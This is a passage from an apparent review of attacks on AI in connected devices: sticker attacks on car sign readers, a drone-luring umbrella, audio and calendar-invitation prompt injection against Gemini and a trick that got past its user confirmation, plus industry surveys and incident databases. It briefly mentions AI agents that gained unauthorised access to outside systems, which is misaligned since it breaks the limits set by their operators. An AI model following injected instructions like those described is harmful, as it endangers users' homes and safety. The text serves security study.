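| Reading handwritten digits | 59 | 47 | 9 | 74 |

Paul and Zuzak explain that the test needs at least five traces to be statistically valid. Having too few traces would explain missed attacks, but does not easily explain the false alarms. If the new traces came from the same distribution as the old ones, a threshold of 10<sup>−5</sup> should give at most about one false alarm in 100,000 checks, however few traces the owner used. The experiment produced between 26 and 77 per 100 checks. Either the later traces must have differed from the baseline in some other way, or something about how the team ran the test must have caused the false alarms, so the perfect results with five traces need independent confirmation.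 Even if those results are correct, no false alarms in 400 checks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%.

The owner also has to record the baseline separately for every device, and again after each change to the model, in a setting where nobody could have tampered with it. If the supplier's model already contained a backdoor, the backdoor would become part of the baseline. A failing component or a change in temperature can also alter the power consumption, so after an alarm the owner still has to find out whether the model or the hardware caused it.

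## Tests on products in use

In most experiments so far, researchers trained the model themselves or took it out of a product before attacking it. In a finished product, the model works alongside other software, which may correct its mistakes or act on them. Researchers have also attacked cars, drones and home assistants that anyone can buy, usually without access to the model inside.

### Stickers on road signs

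Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads road signs and displays them to the driver. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind. Most later studies attacked academic models instead. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six attacks that use printed stickers or posters. The inventors had tested only two of these on real cars, each on a single car model.

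Wang's team, which presented its results at the NDSS security conference in 2025, borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The team agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars exactly, but they are four of these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

The team tested three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already fooled models other than the ones their inventors developed them on. In each attack, a sticker on a real sign is meant to stop the system from detecting the sign. The team couldn't see inside the cars' models, so it used two public models to design the stickers. None of the attack code was public, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the published descriptions and conversations with the inventors.

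The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. A driver approached each sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times per sticker. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before reaching it, or a speed-limit sign on passing it. In every run without stickers, the cars displayed all the signs they supported.

| Car | Stickers that hid a stop sign | Stickers that hid a 25 mph sign | Stores a sign after it disappears |
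|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0 of 6 | Sign not supported | No |
| Car 2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3 | Sign not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4 | Sign not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, both in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when the attacks were used on an unfamiliar model. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had also fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test. One of the two successful stickers used RP2, whose original rate was only 18.9%, so results on academic models were a poor guide to which attack would work on a car.

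Although the overall rate was low, Car 2's display missed the stop sign every time with the right sticker. Three failures also don't prove that an attack never works, since a sticker that succeeds half the time would fail three times in a row in one test out of eight. Wang and colleagues believe more runs would have given the same results, and point out that the light would have changed during a much longer session.

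They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure counts every car sold by all five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four of them.

Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars, including Car 2's. The paper reports no fix.

### How a stored sign changes the attack

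To find out why so many stickers failed, the team showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still responded as if the sign were there. Their systems keep a sign in memory until the car has passed its position, whereas ordinary tracking software keeps an object for at most about three seconds after last detecting it.

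The car stores a sign after a single reading, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the model during the whole approach, but one who wants the car to display a sign that doesn't exist needs to fool it only once.

Suppose the approach consists of m intervals, each just long enough for the system to store a sign, and let f<sub>i</sub> be the chance that the attack works in interval i. In simplified form, the chances of success over the whole approach are:

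hiding a real sign = f<sub>1</sub> × f<sub>2</sub> × … × f<sub>m</sub>

displaying a fake sign = 1 − (1 − f<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − f<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − f<sub>m</sub>)

If both attacks work half the time in each of five intervals, hiding succeeds in 3.1% of approaches because it must work in every interval, while faking succeeds in 96.9% because it only has to work once. Averaged over single images, both would score 50%. When the two attacks have equal rates in each interval, faking is never harder than hiding, since an attack that works in every interval also works at least once.

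Wang and colleagues used this calculation to reassess hiding attacks on academic models to which the attacker had full access:

| Attack | Average success on single images | Estimated success with sign storage |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE did badly because it worked on only 3.1% of images taken 15 to 20 metres from the sign. The system would nearly always read the sign at that range, however well FTE worked at other distances.

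The multiplication assumes that success in one interval is independent of success in the next. But a sticker that works in a certain light will probably still work a second later, so the estimates may overstate how hard it is to hide.

Sign storage also can't fully explain the results on the cars. All six stickers failed on Car 1, which doesn't store signs, and the only car that any sticker fooled was Car 2, which does. Wang and colleagues call storage one potential major factor and leave the other causes to later work.

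The low test speed probably also made the attack harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If the system needs one second to store a sign, it gets about 22 chances at the lower speed and four at the higher. A sticker with an independent 80% chance of hiding the sign each second would hide it for the whole approach less than 1% of the time at 5 mph and about 41% of the time at 30 mph.

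The team tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the 6.67% excludes faking attacks, which stored signs make easier. For SIB on unfamiliar academic models, the team estimated a success rate of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for faking one.

Software outside the model affects other driving functions as well. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks that made an object detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the complete driving system. It also cites a case in which patterned patches on the road surface caused an automated lane-centring system to leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

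### Drones that fly too close

Some camera drones can follow a person automatically. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that uses a patterned umbrella to draw such a drone in until it crashes or someone can catch it. They tested it on three commercial drones: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1.

The tracking model draws a box around the person in each video frame. If the box shrinks, the control software flies the drone closer, as it would if the person were moving away. The pattern on the umbrella makes the model draw the box too small.

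Suppose a drone is set to stay 10 metres from a person. The person's size in the image is inversely proportional to the distance, so if the model's estimate is half the true size, the drone settles at 5 metres. To bring it to 2 metres, the pattern has to reduce the estimate to a fifth of the true size, even though the umbrella fills much more of the image at that distance. Xie's team designed its pattern to keep working as the drone approaches, which earlier attacks on tracking models hadn't needed to do.

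The team first tested the attack on a drone it had built around a model it knew completely, and the attack succeeded every time. It also demonstrated attacks that ended in a capture or a crash on three commercial drones, without access to their models, but the 100% success rate applies only to the home-built drone. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), the experiments lasted about a year and took place in various outdoor settings, not just the sunny car park.

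The person holding the umbrella may have a good reason to use it, such as a stalker flying the drone, but the same method could bring down a police or border-patrol drone. DroneXL (2026) reports that Shaoyuan Xie, the lead author, wants people to reconsider using autonomous drones in public or security-critical settings until these vulnerabilities are addressed.

### Sounds that the owner didn't make

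Two attacks from the late 2010s, DolphinAttack and Light Commands, reached voice assistants through their microphones. DolphinAttack carried spoken commands on ultrasound, which people can't hear, and Light Commands used a laser beam of varying brightness. In both cases, the microphone turned the input into a signal resembling ordinary speech. The speech model then recognised the command correctly, so the weakness was in the microphone and in the assistant's acceptance of commands from any voice.

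The content of a sound can itself be an attack on an assistant built on a large language model. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes laboratory tests of prompt injection by audio. In one smart-home example, the agent received a harmless request to turn up the air conditioning and, at the same time, an instruction to ignore that request and switch off the burglar alarm. It switched off the alarm. This laboratory result doesn't establish that a particular product would do the same in a noisy living room.

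### Instructions in a calendar invitation

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) placed instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. The instructions made Google's Gemini assistant open windows, switch on a boiler and turn on lights in an apartment.

Gemini has a central language model that plans a task and hands parts of it to agents, smaller components with access to services such as Google Calendar or Google Home. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned the event titles, including the attacker's text. This text was an instruction to the central model to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then operate a household device.

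Google had already tried to prevent one agent from starting another by letting only the central model start agents and by keeping each agent's working data private. But the calendar agent had to pass its answer, including the hidden instructions, to the central model. The central model could then use the Google Home agent to open a window, which the calendar agent couldn't do itself.

An attacker needed the victim's email address and had to send an invitation that would appear in the victim's calendar. The victim then had to ask Gemini about the calendar and give one of the expected replies. Users can block invitations from strangers, but that wouldn't stop a former partner or a colleague.

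The three researchers attacked only their own accounts and devices and recorded the results on video. They don't report how many attempts each demonstration took. The paper describes 14 attacks, including deleting appointments, leaking emails and starting a video call. For one attack, planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory, the paper relies on another researcher's earlier demonstration.

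### The researchers' risk ratings

Nassi and colleagues rated each attack with a method adapted from a car-security standard, ISO/SAE 21434. It combines an impact rating with a likelihood score. The impact is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. For the three household attacks, the ratings were:

| Action | Worst harm | Risk | Risk with the proposed defences |
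|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Critical (privacy) | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Moderate (safety) | High | Low |
| Turning on the lights | Moderate (safety) | High | Low |

The researchers gave the windows the highest rating, "critical", because someone could photograph the resident through an open window. They rated the danger of burglary one step lower, as "severe".

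The likelihood score averages six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. According to the paper's description, the attacks need only a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine action by the user (2). The average is 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5. "Very likely" starts at 2.4, so taking one point off any factor would lower the attacks' rating to "likely" and the windows' risk from critical to very high.

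In this scheme, "likely" means practical to carry out. The score doesn't measure how many people attempt the attack, so an easy attack that nobody has used could still count as very likely.

The paper concludes that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but 10 of the 14 threats it lists are in that range, which is 71%.

The last column of the table is also a judgement. The researchers assumed that a set of defences would force an attacker to use a cluster of graphics processors, advanced AI skills and months of work, but they didn't build the defences and attack them. They lowered the scores on that assumption, which brought the average to 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17. This is just below the 1.2 at which the attacks would count as moderately likely and the windows as high risk again.

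### Google's fix and a way around it

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop a response. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five defences:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other content and remove them.
- Extra instructions around the content remind the model to do only what the user asked.
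- Gemini doesn't load external images and removes suspicious links from its answers.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions.
- A notice tells the user when Gemini has blocked an attack.

In a statement printed in the paper, Google added that it had extended confirmation to device control and had rerun the researchers' attacks, with many variations, to check the fix. It gave no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how often a new variation would still work. Google also called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them.

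User confirmation can work even if Gemini fails to recognise the hidden instructions and follows them, because the window stays shut until the user agrees. But the user has to understand the question, and Or Yair, one of the three researchers, later found a way to keep users from understanding it.

Fadilpašić's *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (2026) reported on this second attack, in which the instructions arrived in phone notifications. According to Rambler's *Gemini на Android можно было обмануть через обычное уведомление*, Yair got past the confirmation by making Gemini display the real request in another language, or hide it in a link, while asking a harmless question aloud. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, Gemini treated the answer as permission for the real request. Yair's demonstrations again included control of household devices.

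Yair reported the problem on 17 August 2025, about two months after Google published its list of defences. Google has since fixed it on its own servers, so users don't need to install anything. In a later post about its defences, Google described indirect prompt injection as a kind of problem that nobody solves once and moves on from.

Yair could also plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory, which Google stores with the user's account. Blocking new attacks wouldn't remove such an entry, so a victim might still have to find and delete it. For household devices, Nassi and colleagues suggest that Gemini should list the actions it has taken and offer a button to reverse each one. The button could close a window that an attacker had opened, but it couldn't undo the consequences, such as a burglary.

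### Model weaknesses and ordinary flaws

A product can have both a vulnerable model and conventional security flaws, and fixing one may not fix the other. DJI's drones are an example. DroneXL contrasts the umbrella attack with a 2023 study from Ruhr University Bochum, in which researchers decoded the unencrypted identification signals that DJI drones broadcast, which revealed the pilot's location. Encrypting the signals would protect the pilot but wouldn't affect the umbrella attack, which exploits the tracking model.

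The attack on Gemini was possible because the model failed to separate the user's instructions from text in a calendar invitation, but the damage depended on what the assistant had permission to do. Google could train the model to ignore instructions in invitations, or use ordinary software to stop a calendar entry from leading to a Google Home command. An owner can disconnect smart windows from the assistant without waiting for Google to do either.

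The distinction affects counts of attacks on AI. A count of attacks on voice assistants would include DolphinAttack and Light Commands, but a strict count of attacks on machine-learning models probably would not.

### What the success rates can't measure

One successful test proves that an attack is possible on that product under those conditions. Car 2's missing stop sign and the opened windows are both proof of this kind, and neither attack required access to the model. These tests don't show how often such attacks happen, because the researchers chose what to attack and how.

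The 6.67% rate for road signs depends on which stickers and cars the team included. It would be 10% (2 in 20) without FTE, and 33% (2 in 6) for the stop sign on Car 2 alone. These figures don't measure the chance of meeting such a sticker on the road, which could be close to zero.

Failed attacks on products, like those in laboratories, may go unpublished. The paper by Wang and colleagues is unusual in reporting 28 failures in detail. If they had published only their two successes, readers would have correctly learned that stickers can defeat a popular car with perfect reliability, but would have missed most of the findings.

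The Gemini demonstrations give no total from which to calculate a success rate. Mondo's *Noćna mora na Androidu* reports no evidence that criminals used the notification attack before Google fixed it. How reassuring this is depends on how likely it is that someone would have noticed such an attack.

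## What organisations and incident records report

Organisations rarely describe attacks on their machine-learning models. In a 2022 survey of 139 practitioners, only five described an attack they had experienced. Public incident databases hold thousands of entries, but they mix attacks on AI with accidents, misuse and ordinary software flaws.

### Engineers who build connected devices

Gopalakrishna, Anandayuvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *If security is required*, studied engineers who put machine learning into connected devices. They advertised an online survey on Reddit, Hacker News, social networks and a university mailing list for five weeks in spring 2021. It drew 25 responses, 14 of them complete. They then interviewed four respondents: two from hardware vendors, one from a start-up and one from a company that sells machine-learning services.

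The interviewees worried most that someone would copy their models. One system architect described the danger of an intruder reading a model from a device's memory while it runs. The worry is reasonable, given that other researchers extracted about 16,500 models from phone apps, but the paper reports no case of an engineer's model being stolen. It calls theft a consistent concern among practitioners, a claim that seems to rest mainly on the four interviews.

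More than half of the respondents had dealt with a security vulnerability in their current product. About a third had dealt with one to three entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known flaws, and another third with four or more. These figures include weaknesses that were found but never attacked, and the paper doesn't separate flaws in the models from flaws in the surrounding software.

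Code review was the most common way of checking security, chosen by 42% of respondents. The survey form accidentally allowed only one answer, so this is probably the share who use it as their main method. Code review can find a badly protected update channel, but reading the program that loads a model won't reveal a backdoor in the model's weights.

Many respondents said they collect new data after a product is on sale and send out improved models as software updates. A company that already does this can replace a damaged model without visiting each device, but it is also exposed to poisoned data and altered updates. One interviewee said it "becomes a nightmare" if training data does not come from a trusted source.

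Companies also rely on models and tools they haven't checked. Respondents often took models from academic research, either unchanged or adapted to their product. The start-up's chief architect said there was little his company could do about a security hole in TensorFlow, the software it used to build models. If a fault came with an outside model or tool, the company might have no sound earlier version to go back to.

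Cost limited what engineers did about these risks. A senior developer said that a company must first decide whether security is required, since buyers may not pay for protection they can't see. Gopalakrishna and colleagues found that engineers invest less in security when it isn't an explicit requirement.

The survey percentages are weak evidence about the industry. Of the respondents who gave their current position, 40.9% were students, which matches 9 out of 22. With so few responses, one person can shift a result by four points or more. The interviews are more useful because three of the four interviewees had at least 20 years' experience, but four people are too few to show how common a practice is. The fieldwork also predates the assistants built on large language models that researchers later attacked through calendar invitations.

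### What organisations feared in 2020

An earlier study covered a wider range of organisations but few connected devices. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, including cybersecurity firms, healthcare providers and government bodies. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, who in smaller organisations were sometimes the same person. They asked which attack would affect the organisation most:

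| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model theft | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data) | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Evasion with altered digital inputs | 2 |
| Evasion with altered physical objects | 0 |

The votes add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack. The paper's list of organisation types also adds up to 29, so the team may have counted one organisation twice.

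Evasion, the attack that researchers study most, got only two votes, and physical evasion, such as putting stickers on road signs, got none. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because the organisations had no cars or drones. Publicity may have influenced the votes for poisoning. One financial company mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted abuse in 2016 after users fed it abusive messages.

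The question was about possible harm, not past attacks. One security analyst said his organisation faced targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

The paper's introduction reports that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models, while its findings section reports 22 of the 25 that answered. Both are close to 90%. All eight researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells cloud machine learning and security products. Security vendors that publish surveys have a similar interest in finding that customers are unprotected, and their figures are weaker evidence than the paper's when they don't publish the sample and the exact question.

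### Attacks that practitioners had seen

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked directly about experience. They recruited 139 practitioners, largely through direct messages and online communities for machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows. The survey then asked them to describe what had happened:

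| Description | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other conventional attack, such as a botnet or unauthorised crypto-mining | 4 |
| Missing or too vague to classify | 9 |

Only the five replies in the first two rows describe attacks on machine learning, and they come from 3.6% of the sample. Using 17.3% as the rate of attacks on AI models would overstate that rate almost fivefold, unless many of the vague replies also referred to such attacks.

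Only two replies, both among the three evasion reports, clearly involve connected devices. In both cases, autonomous vehicles misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Excluding these cases leaves three attacks (2.2% of the sample), none involving a connected device.

The other evasion report was about job seekers who flooded a recruitment system to improve their chances. In one of the poisoning cases, a partner company's employees were assigned to label training data, but they felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. This was label flipping by insiders, who needed no knowledge of the model and no special software.

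The count of five may also be too low. In answer to a later question, one respondent described users who tested comments against a spam filter and told each other how to get past it. The five don't include this, though it was at least an attempt at evasion. The survey asked about any past experience, so its figures don't give a yearly rate.

To check the answers about concern, Grosse and colleagues also asked about an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still said they were highly concerned about it. Ratings of concern therefore partly reflect how alarming a description sounds.

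None of the 24 clearly reported the theft of a model. Some of the data breaches may have included one, and the victim may never find out, because the original model keeps working normally after it is copied. A lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence that no model was stolen than that no attack stopped a machine.

### How many systems outsiders can reach

In 2023, the same research group ran a larger survey, this time mainly about access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners who could reach their training data, their models, and the models' inputs and outputs. They compared the answers with what six types of attack require. The table gives the share of respondents whose systems gave an outsider enough access for each attack, with white-box and black-box evasion listed separately:

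| Attack | Access the outsider needs | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | The inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction by queries | The inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Poisoning | The training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor planted through training data | The training data, and later the inputs | 4.7% |
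| Attribute inference (working out properties of the training data from the weights) | The model's weights | 4.8% |

An attacker could try to copy about a third of the systems by querying them, but these figures don't show that anyone had tried. The figures are shares of all respondents, including those who skipped a question, so the shares among those who answered are somewhat higher.

An attacker with some access may still not be allowed enough queries for the attack to work. About 15% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, and about another 15% set no limit. Most of the rest allowed none or didn't answer. HopSkipJump, which uses many queries to search for a detector's boundary, would be much harder to use with fewer than 100 queries than with no limit.

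The low figures for poisoning and backdoors cover only attackers who can reach the training data directly. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) adapted third-party models with their own data, and such a model could already contain a backdoor. Attackers can also publish false data and wait for a company to collect it. More than half of the respondents who kept their training data closed to outsiders used some data from public sources.

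The 4.1% figure for white-box evasion is probably too low for connected devices. A company that sells cameras may honestly answer that outsiders have no access to its model, even though a buyer can open the camera and read the memory chip. Grosse and colleagues accept that their survey covers only the routes practitioners know about, and that the real exposure may be higher. Still, 4.1% is far below the 50% of attack studies in the industrial IoT review that assume only white-box access.

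### A newer but smaller survey

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). They recruited some participants at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be several years older than the paper.

Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. If the 12 had been a random sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 72%. One participant pointed out that many of these systems have embedded or IoT components that an attacker could reverse-engineer. The device engineers had expressed the same worry in 2021.

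The team asked eight participants with experience of neural networks which attack was most likely. Five chose poisoning, two chose evasion and one chose reverse engineering. Poisoning came first in 2020 too, but both questions were about what people expected, so the answers don't add to the count of attacks. The academic half of the study doesn't either, because its 15 students were there to try out two training exercises.

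### Databases of incidents

Surveys depend on what respondents remember and choose to tell, whereas databases collect cases that somebody has already made public. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, proposed a standard way to report AI security incidents. The current version of the paper compares nine existing collections, with counts as of July 2026:

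| Collection | Entries | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | AI incidents of all kinds |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Reproducible security flaws that users submit |
| AI Risk Database | Over 2,000 | Reproducible AI security flaws |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Over 1,500 | Ethical problems, security flaws and harmful uses of AI |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | The same broad range |
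| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | 200 | Harmful uses of AI |
| Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures | 136 | Weaknesses and misuse of language models |
| Collection by Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Security and other incidents, reported anonymously |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Attacks and other incidents from research and the media |

Adding these numbers together would be misleading, because the same event can appear in several collections and a flaw listed in Huntr may never have harmed anyone. ATLAS, a catalogue of attack methods maintained by the US non-profit organisation MITRE, includes cases from research papers as well as news reports, so not all of its 31 entries are criminal attacks. That count may also be older than July 2026, because the paper's reference for it dates from 2024.

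None of the nine totals separates connected devices from other systems, so they don't measure how often attackers target cameras, meters or factory controllers. The reporting scheme that Bieringer and colleagues propose would make such a count easier, because it covers the hardware involved and whether the system worked in the physical or digital world.

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones into a collection of 32 incidents. They found that many of the incidents came from neglecting established security and privacy practices, and they suggest that access control may help against direct attacks on AI. In the pump example, a strong password on the gateway and a protected model file could stop tampering without any change to the model.

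Some databases also record whether harm was intentional. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, draws on more than 200 incidents and divides them into intentional and unintentional harm. Intentional harm can occur without an attack on a model. For example, a fraudster can imitate someone's voice with AI while the model works as its developer designed it to.

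Automatic sorting could make large databases easier to search, but it adds its own errors. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify reports in the AI Incident Database. MIT warns that reporting is voluntary and the reports vary in quality.

Bieringer and colleagues tested a similar approach with ChatGPT. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels two coders share divided by the number that either of them used. Agreement averaged 0.71 among three people who labelled the same five incidents, and was about 0.55 between ChatGPT and human coders. MIT's system is different, so it may do better or worse.

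### What counts as an incident

The number of incidents also depends on the definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident if it involves an AI system and causes harm. Other definitions include near misses. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident more narrowly. It must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, and it must also lead to at least one of these harms:

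- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The Gemini demonstrations would probably fall outside this definition, because the researchers opened windows and switched on a boiler in their own test and harmed nobody. Copying a manufacturer's model could count as a violation of intellectual property rights, even though every device keeps working.

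A botnet that overloads a security camera could qualify too, if the camera's person detector stops working and a burglar gets in. The botnet's operator might not know that the camera contains a model. One database could reasonably class this as an attack on AI and another as an ordinary break-in.

Sometimes the AI system is the attacker. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside systems. These incidents are serious, but they are not evidence of how often someone attacks a model in a camera or a factory.

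Bieringer and colleagues also want reports to record the attacker's intent, which would separate attacks from accidents. Intent can be difficult to establish. In the two vehicle cases in the 2022 survey, the people closest to the errors couldn't tell whether anyone had caused them.

### Ordinary break-ins

Attackers have easier ways to take over a connected device than fooling its model. In 2016, the Mirai botnet infected hundreds of thousands of devices, including cameras and routers, mainly by trying factory-set passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. Other botnets spread through known software flaws that owners haven't patched.

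These methods work on a large scale because the same password or flaw gives access to every device that shares it. An attacker who wants to fool the pump's vibration model, however, has to learn about that model and find a way to influence its sensor, and may hide only a single fault by doing so. Pustozerova and colleagues make the same point about AI security in general. They write that the research literature is large but documented incidents are few, because attackers prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen credentials.

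These counts can't give a reliable ratio because they use different units. Botnet researchers count infected devices, surveys count respondents, and databases count reports. Botnets are also easier to observe from outside, because infected devices send out traffic as they search for others to infect, while an altered vibration signal may leave no trace beyond the factory.

Most botnet operators who take over a gateway have no reason to change its model, but an owner who only removes the malware can't be sure the model is unchanged.

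### Why attacks go unrecorded

An attack enters a database only if someone notices it, recognises it as an attack and reports it. Suppose that factories suffer 1,000 evasion attacks and 100 break-ins in which criminals lock a gateway and demand a ransom:

| | Evasion | Ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Staff notice a problem | 100 | 100 |
| Staff recognise an attack | 20 | 100 |
| Company reports it | 5 | 50 |

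Incident records could show ten times as many ransom attacks as evasion attacks even if evasion were ten times as common, provided ransom attacks were far more likely to be detected and disclosed. These numbers are invented and aren't evidence of hidden evasion attacks. But readers can't tell from the counts which attack is more common unless both are about equally likely to be detected and disclosed.

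Models also make mistakes without an attacker, which makes attacks hard to recognise. A machine-learning engineer told Gopalakrishna and colleagues that slight distortions in a client's test data used to reduce accuracy badly.

EU rules require companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to reveal an attack that builds up gradually. In the pump example, forged readings took a year to raise the alarm limit to a dangerous level. An investigator with only six months of logs would see readings that were already far too high and would have no record of when the rise began.

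Companies that recognise an attack may still not report it. Some of the people who reviewed the reporting scheme by Bieringer and colleagues called it bureaucratic and said it asked for information that the person reporting wouldn't have or that a company wouldn't want to share. Pustozerova and colleagues also gathered concerns that reports could leak confidential data and that attackers could target the reporting system.

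Financial disclosures don't fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with company disclosures, includes a quarterly filing from April 2026. The filing lists prompt injection and the compromise of model weights among the company's risks, along with the possibility that attempts to fix a security incident may fail. Such risk statements don't show how often these events have happened.

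Reporting may improve as it becomes compulsory. The EU's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI applies from August 2026. However, the EU has postponed the main requirements for these systems, including the logging rules, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Until then, evidence of an attack will depend largely on which records companies choose to keep.

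## Experiments in repairing a compromised model

Few attacks are on record, so almost all the evidence on how to repair a model comes from experiments. Researchers damage a model on purpose, try to repair it, and compare its accuracy at each stage.

### The share of lost accuracy recovered

Let A<sub>0</sub> be a model's accuracy before an attack, A<sub>1</sub> its accuracy afterwards and A<sub>2</sub> its accuracy after the repair. The share of the lost accuracy that the repair recovered is

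R = (A<sub>2</sub> − A<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (A<sub>0</sub> − A<sub>1</sub>)

A full repair gives R = 1, and a repair that changes nothing gives R = 0.

In the GAN-based poisoning experiment mentioned earlier, which Alsaidlani and colleagues reviewed, the attack reduced accuracy from 0.998 to 0.635, and filtering raised it to 0.967. Filtering regained 0.332 of the 0.363 lost, so R is about 91%.

The repaired model still made more errors than the original. The error rate was 0.2% before the attack and 3.3% after the repair, so on 1,000 inputs the original model would make about two mistakes and the repaired one about 33. Both rates matter to an owner who needs very few errors.

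Alsaidlani and colleagues warn that such a recovery may not carry over to other poisoning attacks. The numbers probably come from *Towards Generative Adversarial Network on Industrial Internet of Things* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2022), in which a neural network learned to recognise industrial components, although the review's table lists the model as an intrusion detector. If that paper is the source, the 91% is weak evidence of how well filtering would repair a detector of network attacks.

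R also may not reflect a backdoor at all. The backdoored pump model described earlier scores every clean recording correctly, so A<sub>0</sub> and A<sub>1</sub> are equal and there is no loss to recover. If planting the backdoor had instead lowered accuracy from 98% to 96%, and extra training had restored it to 98%, R would be 100% even if the trigger still silenced the alarm every time. Experimenters therefore report a separate attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output.

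One defence in the industrial review cut the attack's success rate from 98–100% to 0–3% and lowered accuracy on clean data by one to three points. It relies partly on STRIP, which blends each input with other images and flags the input if the model's answer hardly changes. Blocking triggered inputs protects the system, but the backdoor may remain in the weights. An owner can also measure the success rate only for triggers that someone has found.

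### Retraining on attacked inputs

An owner may retrain a model after an evasion attack so that the same attack fails next time. In *Defending the Defender*, Sheikh, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this on ToN-IoT, a public collection of 461,043 records of IoT network traffic. They generated 400,000 altered records with a GAN, tested three detectors on them, and then retrained the detectors on both the original and altered records. One of the detectors was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences.

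| Model | Accuracy on original data | Under attack | After retraining | Share recovered | Training time before | Training time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99% | 61% | 96% | 92% | 32 s | 8 min 51 s |
| Simple neural network | 99% | 43% | 80% | 66% | 18 min 22 s | 32 min 23 s |
| LSTM | 98% | 57% | 98% | 100% | About 45 min | 58 min 16 s |

The random forest's training time grew almost 17-fold, to nine minutes, although the training data less than doubled. A cloud server could still handle this easily. The team could not train the LSTM on its ordinary computer and needed a graphics processor, so a gateway could run the repaired model but probably not train it.

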